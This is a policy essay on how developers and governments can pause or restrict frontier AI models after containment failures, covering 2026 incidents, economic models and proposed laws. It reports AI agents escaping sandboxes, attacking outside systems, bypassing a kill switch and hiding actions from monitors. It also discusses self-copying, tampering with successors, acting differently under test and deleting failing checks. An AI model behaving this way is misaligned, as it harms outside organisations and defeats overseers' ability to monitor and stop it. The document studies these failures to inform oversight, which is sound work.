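The aviation reporting system spares the pilot a fine or a suspension, but the regulator can still ground an unsafe aircraft. For an AI developer, having to withdraw a model may be the most expensive consequence of reporting a problem. A regulator could promise not to fine a company that reports promptly, but it could not promise to take no action on a dangerous model without defeating the purpose of the report.

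Mandatory tests help with part of the remaining problem. If every developer has to run the same tests in front of outsiders, a company cannot avoid a bad result by choosing not to look for it. Whistleblower protection and independent assessors inside the company would make discovery more likely, and in the example above, any chance over 20% gives the company more to lose by hiding a failure than by reporting it. Regulators depend on companies' willingness to search for failures that no test anticipates, so they have good reason to be more lenient when a company reports a failure itself than when somebody else uncovers it.

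### A sudden jump after a pause

A pause in training does not necessarily stop chip factories or the search for more efficient methods. If both continue, developers will be able to train a much larger model when the pause ends than when it began. Researchers call this stored-up potential a compute overhang. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a 2023 OpenAI essay, Altman suggested that reaching very powerful AI sooner could make the transition more gradual, because less of an overhang would have built up.

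Suppose the largest training run would normally use four times as much computing power each year. After a two-year pause, the next run could use 16 times as much as the last one. Testers would then face a large increase in capability all at once, without the intermediate model they would otherwise have examined. If containment failed, they would have had little chance to prepare for the new model.

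The size of the jump depends on how much work continues. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, but they would still want many to serve customers and could later switch these to training. Researchers would also find it harder to improve their methods if they could not try them on large models. A restriction on a single model might create no overhang, because its developer would use the chips for something else.

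A regulator can also lift a pause in stages. Under the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, a company that has waited could use only as much of its stored computing power in each period as the regulator's cap allowed. A regulator who receives very good news might still raise the cap a long way, so preventing a jump would also require a limit on the size of each increase.

They also prove that, among policies with the best worst-case result, the speed limit is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. That is relevant to the jump, because developers who expect a pause to collapse under pressure have more reason to stockpile chips for when it does.

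### Learning through use

Restrictions may also delay the discovery of harms. Joshua Gans examines this possibility with a two-period model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In each period, a regulator decides how widely people may use AI. Full use brings a benefit b. The AI is harmful with probability μ, in which case full use also causes damage d, which is greater than b.

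The key assumption is that, if the AI is harmful, the regulator's chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible use it has allowed. The regulator therefore learns nothing if it allows no use and is certain to discover the harm if it allows full use.

When the regulator can withdraw the AI after discovering harm, allowing full use from the start is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

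The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which society gets only if the AI has proved harmless, and δ is a number below one that makes later benefits count for less. Full use is worthwhile if the total is above zero, which means that μ must be below (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the second bracket, but his own formula for the total gives a plus.)

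For example, let b be 1, d be 4 and δ be 0.9. If nobody could learn from using the AI, the regulator should allow it only when the chance of harm is below 25%. Because people do learn from using it, the limit rises to about 39%. At a 30% chance of harm, society should expect to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second, an expected net gain of 0.43.

Models that favour delay, such as Acemoglu and Lensman's, assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". In the example, if laboratory tests find the harm 80% of the time, keeping the AI off the market for the first period is worth 0.47, slightly more than immediate use. If they find it only half the time, waiting is worth about 0.23. Delay is better than early use only if tests can find more than about three-quarters of the harms that use would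 reveal.

It also matters whether the regulator can reverse its decision. If the AI in the example had to stay in full use even after it proved harmful, society would lose 0.38. Gans's general results compare the best amount of early use with the best amount if nobody could learn anything. An optimist here is a regulator who would allow the AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

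| How people discover harm | If use is reversible | If use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | More early use | Less for an optimist; possibly more for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Less for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Gans considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and largely leaves catastrophes aside. He thinks laboratories are good at finding a technology's direct effects but poor at finding effects that depend on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless at first but change people's behaviour once millions use it.

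Containment failures are direct effects, which developers can find without releasing a model. Gans's argument therefore gives little reason to release a model that has just broken out of a test. It better supports releasing a model whose remaining dangers depend on what customers do with it, provided the developer can still withdraw it, which would be impossible after publishing the weights.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy between immediate release and indefinite delay. A regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator approves or withdraws the system based on the results. In their model, this policy gives the best outcome for society. A tax on expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their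 beliefs.

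## Choosing a restriction and the conditions for lifting it

A restriction should match whatever explanation of the failure the evidence has not ruled out. The main options, from narrowest to widest, are to:

1. repair the test environment
2. stop the affected run
3. suspend a class of training
4. limit internal deployment
5. release the model with some capabilities withheld
6. withhold the model from release
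7. delay the next model.

A developer can combine several of these, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

### Repairing the test and stopping the run

Repairing the environment takes engineering time and closes the route the model took, but it does not change the model. Repair alone is therefore enough only if the fault in the environment explains the behaviour. After OpenAI repaired its shared software service in early July, agents were back on the internet within days.

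OpenAI's later repairs were broader. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now isolates code written by models more strictly and has removed potentially vulnerable shared services. It also wants to prevent an agent that breaks into one component from reaching the internet or other internal networks. The company says this work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

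Stopping a run ends whatever the model is doing in it, but other runs may use the same model or the same weak environment. Developers usually lose little progress by stopping, because they save copies of a model during training and can restart from an earlier one.

It is difficult to get someone to stop the run in time. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw a warning and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity when its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so the pause could come an hour after detection. An hour can be too long. In an earlier test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

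The rule also protects only the runs that OpenAI monitors. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI did not monitor every run with tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

### Suspending a class of training

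A developer can suspend every run with a particular feature when stopping one run is not enough, either because many runs share the same weakness or because training itself may be teaching the behaviour. Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed this work case by case and let some of it resume under new controls.

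OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI slowed down because of both the breach and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in the company's safety framework.

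Anthropic took similar steps. In a post of 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (where models practise tasks) for several weeks.

Suspending a class of training stops it from rewarding the bad behaviour and gives staff time to make repairs. Pre-training and any work outside the class can continue. But the suspension may also stop the training that would correct the model. OpenAI tried to limit this problem by moving safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first.

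The August measures did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed both on 1 October. OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

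### Limiting use inside the company

A developer can let a few people test a model while keeping it away from most employees, the company's private code and work on its successor. This limits what the model can damage and how much it can speed up further development. But the testers remain exposed to it, and someone could still steal the weights. The developer also loses the model's help with ordinary work.

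Anthropic recently delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI has restored internal access in stages after pausing a model's use. It told IT Brief New Zealand that limited use had revealed behaviour its earlier tests missed, and that it used those failures to build better tests and safeguards. It has also relaxed some of the new controls to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A company that relaxes controls should repeat its tests with the new settings, because earlier results apply to the stricter ones.

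A narrower limit applies only to building the next model. Anthropic says it will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the wait does not apply to security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Some research improves both safety and capability, so someone will have to decide which projects are exempt.

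Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capability research. If a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of that research for about 12% of the time between models, and Amodei's proposal would keep it out for 50% to 75%. Research would slow by less than these percentages, because staff could still use the previous model.

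### Withholding some capabilities or the whole model

A partial release gives the public a model that refuses certain dangerous requests and reserves the full version for selected users. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. These refusals make misuse harder for most people, though a determined user may find a way around them. Defenders outside the selected group lose a useful tool unless the developer offers trusted access, which is limited to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

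A partial release is also risky after a containment failure because a model that refuses a user's request to attack a company might still attack it while doing something else. AISI ran its September simulation with Astra's classifiers off, so it did not measure how often the public version would do this. Before approving a partial release, someone should run the same scenario with the public safeguards on.

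Withholding the whole model avoids harm from customers' use, but also forgoes the revenue and benefits of release. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This is one of the year's clearest cases of unexpected behaviour leading to a restriction on access. Shelving the release did not stop development, and AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

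Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for more capable models. Better classifiers would address that concern, but they would not show that a model stays within its limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had updated its top Mythos and Fable models in the months before the pause.

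### Why keeping a model internal does not make it safe

Withholding a model from release protects customers and other people from the harms of public use, but it may not restrict the most dangerous uses, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes two further dangers. A misaligned model might start unauthorized copies of itself inside the company, or it might tamper with the training of its successor. Either could happen long before release. Apollo therefore argues that testing only the finished model, as outside evaluators often did until recently, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates of the breach support its argument.

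Whoever decides to withhold a model should also specify who may use it internally, what it may access, and whether it may help build another model. Otherwise the developer might respond to a failed test by using the model more heavily in-house.

### Delaying the next model

The broadest restriction on the list is to postpone training a more capable model. This gives the developer time to improve its safeguards before the next model exists, but it leaves current models in use. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's delay did not affect the models already available.

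Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it. A developer could delay training in the same way after a bad test result, but Anthropic did not do so for that reason.

Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. It has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make the weights harder to steal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

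Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But one day's trading is weak evidence of the delay's cost, and the shares had dipped below their offer price the week before.

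The delay also looks smaller beside Anthropic's recent pace. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to measure improvement on well-specified tasks, and its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it does not, Anthropic at its new speed would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

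The delay may still reduce risk if the safety work succeeds, but it does not show that Anthropic is developing AI more slowly than it was a year ago.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible cyber capability |
| OpenAI holds its largest reinforcement learning run | Restarted 28 August | Longer than the two-week pause | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards |
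| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks | Alignment and security work |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | A model's unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic limits internal use of a frontier model | Disclosed 30 November | Until testing and controls allow | Testing and monitoring |
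| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Disclosed 30 November | Until classifiers improve | Misuse |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | November to January | At least six weeks | Higher safety standard; no incident |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model to build the next | Announced 30 November | 14 days for each frontier model | Slower self-improvement |

### When a pause is worth its cost

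A simple calculation shows what people have to believe to support a pause. A pause is worth its cost if

cost of the pause < cut in the chance of disaster × (1 − share undone by rivals) × loss from a disaster

Suppose, for illustration, that a pause costs $25 million and would cut the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points if rivals did not react. If rivals use the time to push ahead and undo half of that benefit, the cut is only 1 percentage point, and the pause is worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than $2.5 billion. If they undo nine-tenths of the benefit, the disaster would have to cost more than $12.5 billion.

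The pause is worth its cost if it would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by just 5 in a million, even if rivals undo half of that reduction.

The two camps disagree about every input:

- **The cost of the pause.** Opponents can reasonably say that $25 million is far too low for a leading developer. At $2.5 billion, a $10 trillion disaster would justify the pause only if it cut the risk by at least 5 in 10,000 before rivals reacted.
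- **The cut in risk.** Supporters who expect more capable models to fail more dangerously think a pause could prevent a great deal. Those who blame the test environment think repairs would achieve most of the same benefit without one.
- **The share undone by rivals.** People worried about China or other American companies put this share high. It could even exceed 100% if the pause gave the lead to a less careful developer, in which case a larger possible disaster would strengthen the argument against pausing.
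- **The loss.** Someone who fears human extinction will consider $10 trillion too low. Someone who expects mainly local accidents will consider it far too high.

Amodei thinks a company's example can improve its rivals' behaviour, because job candidates and customers ask the rivals to match it. If other developers also paused and this increased the benefit by half, the $25 million pause would be worthwhile for any disaster costing more than about $833 million. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to give outside evaluators access, but that costs much less than delaying a model.

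No test could detect a change in risk of 5 in a million. A pause might just as easily increase the risk by that amount, for example by causing a jump in capability when it ends. An enormous possible loss therefore can't justify a pause unless someone explains how the pause would make a disaster less likely. The explanation should cover what staff will repair or learn during the pause, and what evidence would show that they had succeeded.

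### Evidence for lifting a restriction

The person imposing a restriction should write down the conditions for lifting it at the same time. Otherwise the developer may set them later, when it is eager to resume. The conditions should depend on which explanation for the failure is still plausible:

| Remaining explanation | Evidence that would support lifting |
|---|---|
| Faulty environment | Repeated clean runs in a repaired environment |
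| Over-persistence | The model reports failure on impossible tasks that it did not see in training |
| General disregard for limits | The cause is known and corrected, and the model respects limits in many kinds of work |
| Safeguards switched off | The behaviour stays rare with safeguards on, even when testers try to defeat them |

Repeat tests need many runs to show that failures are rare. If testers see no failures in 300 runs, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean runs. Even that rate may be too high for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at once. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way outside the test and that the runs do not influence one another. The second assumption would be false for agents that share a message board.

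OpenAI based its 1 October restart on a different kind of test, in which teams of AI agents tried to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in the company's own services that let them get out of sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, blocked internet access and resumed training. According to the company's statement in The Tribune, none of the escape routes the agents found was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors.

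This check was more demanding than waiting for another accident, but the standard was modest. It could be met even if some routes remained, provided each was hard to exploit or the monitors would see an agent use it. OpenAI also designed the test and judged the results itself, and it did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened. By then its review of past activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

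The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, found other problems, including a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They found the flaw in a pilot review earlier in the year and published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

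A safety case would bring such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British law has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case for resuming training might make three claims: the model has no easy route out of the sandbox, monitors will quickly detect any escape, and staff can stop the model before it does serious harm. The developer would have to support each claim separately. Once OpenAI's repairs are in place, its escape tests support the first claim. The flaw that METR and Redwood found concerns the second, so a reviewer could have required independent confirmation of the fix before training restarted. Unannounced shutdown drills might provide evidence for the third.

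OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared safety standards for the industry. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that they were ready to continue rather than continue until someone else showed that they should stop.

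Developers usually write their own safety cases, which is a weakness. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection to the risk reports that Amodei wants to require. He doubts that anyone can specify such a report tightly enough to stop a company from gaming it, and asks who will decide whether it is adequate. An independent reviewer needs enough access to look for evidence the developer omitted.

### Evaluators inside the company

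An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works at a developer with access close to an employee's. The evaluator can see early versions of a model, read incident reports and check whether staff follow the developer's rules, which someone who tests only the finished model cannot do.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

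Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

These terms followed a dispute in which Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. But evaluators may need the very information a company considers secret. Mowshowitz argues that this is why developers have not fully kept the promise of employee-like access. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access.

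Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, which raises the same doubt about independence as METR's earlier work at OpenAI did. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up is some evidence against that doubt, since it appeared the same autumn Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

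A small team would also have too much work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compares them with the larger teams of government examiners who work inside big banks. His company sells security services, but his point about numbers is sound. Six people might check whether a developer has met the conditions for one restart, but they could not watch every training run.

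An evaluator cannot order a developer to stop, but the developer could promise not to resume training until the evaluator has confirmed the repairs. If the developer resumed training early, the evaluator could at least say so publicly.

### Clinical holds and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop all or part of a drug trial, such as the highest dose, by imposing a clinical hold. It can do this if, for example, participants face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if it lacks the information to judge the risk. The FDA explains what is wrong, and the company submits a response. The FDA then has 30 days to reply, and the trial cannot resume until it agrees.

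Regulators can draw different conclusions from the same event. In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused trials of its Covid-19 vaccine around the world after a participant in Britain became ill. British trials resumed six days later, but the American trial did not resume until 23 October, almost seven weeks after the pause began.

An FDA clinical hold would suit AI well in two respects, because it can be partial and it requires the company to answer specific questions. But a hold protects trial participants by keeping the drug away from them, whereas a model under a hold could still cause harm if employees kept running it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently, which a drug cannot do. And the FDA can compare treated patients with untreated ones, while AI developers have no agreed measure of how safely a model behaves.

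The events that led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX show the danger of choosing too narrow a remedy. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the problem, but allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

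The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Before lifting the order, it required wiring changes, simulator training for pilots, and new software that compared two sensors instead of relying on one. Other countries made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. Investigators also criticised the FAA for delegating much of the original safety approval to Boeing's employees. Letting AI developers certify their own repairs could create a similar risk.

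The comparison with aircraft fails in several ways. Investigators could trace both crashes to a particular system, but developers often can't identify what in a model's training caused its behaviour. Boeing could install the same correction on every aircraft and test it, whereas retraining a model to remove one fault may change how it behaves elsewhere. Withholding a model from the public is also less restrictive than grounding an aircraft, because the developer can keep running the model inside the company.

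## Giving governments the power to restrict

A developer that restricts its own model can lift the restriction whenever it chooses. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants binding rules, arguing that one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law allowing the federal government to halt a frontier model on safety grounds, though members had proposed several.

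### Choices in designing the power

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, has two kinds of trigger for government intervention. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government could intervene if a model's unintended conduct had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It could also intervene because of the conduct itself, for example if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, concealed its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal its developer never intended.

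Harm is easier to prove than intent, but if the trigger is harm, the government cannot act until someone has suffered. A trigger based on conduct can cover a containment failure that hurt nobody, but it may also cover many other incidents. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing check instead of fixing the fault is pursuing a goal its developer never intended. The bill addresses this by requiring any order to be proportionate. Officials could start by limiting access, cutting the model's computing power or disabling one capability before suspending the model or shutting it down.

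Other proposals rely on a forecast of serious harm or on a measured level of capability. A forecast lets officials act before anyone is hurt, but they then have to prove how a model is likely to behave, which test results rarely settle.

Lawmakers must also decide whether events during tests count. In red-teaming, testers provoke bad behaviour to find a model's weaknesses. A duty to report every alarming result would produce more reports than a regulator could handle and give companies a reason to test less. But a law that exempted everything that happens during a test would also exempt attacks on real companies. The law could instead cover any event that reaches a system outside the test, whatever the testers intended. A framework that Senator Maria Cantwell published in October comes close to this. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the framework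 lists agents escaping secure testing environments among the risks that federal standards should address. Developers would have to report any loss of control over their agents.

Whoever decides needs to be quick, competent and hard to pressure, and no single official or body is likely to be all three. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would issue the order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the company could then ask for a review. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated would require a judge's agreement first. That would protect a company from officials with a weak case or a political grudge, but it would take time. A law could combine the two approaches by allowing a short emergency order that lapses unless a court extends it.

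Reporting deadlines affect how much harm a regulator can still prevent. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, and Anthropic's draft would give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so even under the shorter deadline, a report would probably have arrived only after the attack was over.

The penalty has to cost a developer more than it gains by disobeying. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill's maximum fine is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer earning $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so either fine would exceed its daily revenue. One earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might decide to pay the $20 million and carry on. A fine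 set as a share of revenue would avoid this problem.

### What governments can already do

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI in early June 2026. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the order asks developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Submission is voluntary. The order also directs several agencies to develop classified tests.

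Later that month the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls normally keep technology from foreign buyers, but these forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from the public. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls.

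The Kill Switch Act's sponsors attribute the controls to the models' advanced cyber capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. On that account, the government was not responding to either model breaking out of a test. Anthropic did not discover until July that Mythos 5 had published a malicious package during a test.

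Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued. The department lifted the controls but reserved the right to reconsider. That same month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

The administration may now expect to approve frontier models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring such approval would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. It mentions this only in passing and does not explain how a developer gets approval or on what grounds officials refuse it. The claim is plausible given the events of June, because a developer that turned down a request would have reason to fear export controls. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White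 House shared draft standards with the developers in July but had not published them by the end of the month. Officials can use this informal power quickly, but developers cannot know in advance which test results will count against them, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat every company alike.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary too. The companies promise internal controls and outside auditors. A new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The accord itself provides no legal penalty for missing that date.

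California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises in its framework to stop training after a certain test result, breaking that promise could be illegal. But the company writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. SB 53 does not allow the state to block or withdraw a model.

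New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. The amended law is much closer to California's and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. Illinois laws passed before June take effect the following 1 January unless they specify another date, so SB 315 would by default take effect on 1 January 2027.

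The European Union has the clearest legal power to restrict a model. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about such a model, evaluate it, and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of fines at the Kill Switch Act's highest daily rate.

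The AI Act mainly governs models on the European market and exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market. The Commission can therefore control access in Europe, but has little power over a model that a company in California keeps for itself.

| Measure | Dates | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | June 2026 | Review before release, if the developer agrees |
| US export controls | Used 12 to 30 June 2026 | Cutting off access; legal basis disputed |
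| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Voluntary controls and outside audits |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Incident reports and fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Incident reports and fines |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Evaluation, restriction, withdrawal and fines |

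### Proposals in Congress

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). After a government order, the company itself would shut down the system, preserve the weights and records, and confirm what it had done. Officials could then inspect its work. Investigators would need the weights to rerun tests on the model.

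A duty to maintain a working kill switch may be harder to meet than it sounds. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch and bypassed several other safeguards before someone stopped it manually, though the article gives no date or details.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the same day, relies more on regular oversight. It would require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations that the government licenses. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally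 joined her. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three leading bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, whereas the other bills would let them release it unless officials stopped them. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. If a model broke out of one test and then behaved well in the next, officials might not be able to show that it was dangerous, and under the other bills they would then have no grounds to block it. Under MONITOR, the developer could not release the model without first showing that it was safe.

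Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The commerce secretary could block the release of an unacceptably dangerous model, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates models, could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In an outline published on 19 November, she and her co-sponsors promised "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*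 (2026). A discussion draft followed in early December.

Anthropic's draft sets a much higher bar. The government could block a model's release or use only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that no other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own authority. That would rule out the kind of order the Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary issue.

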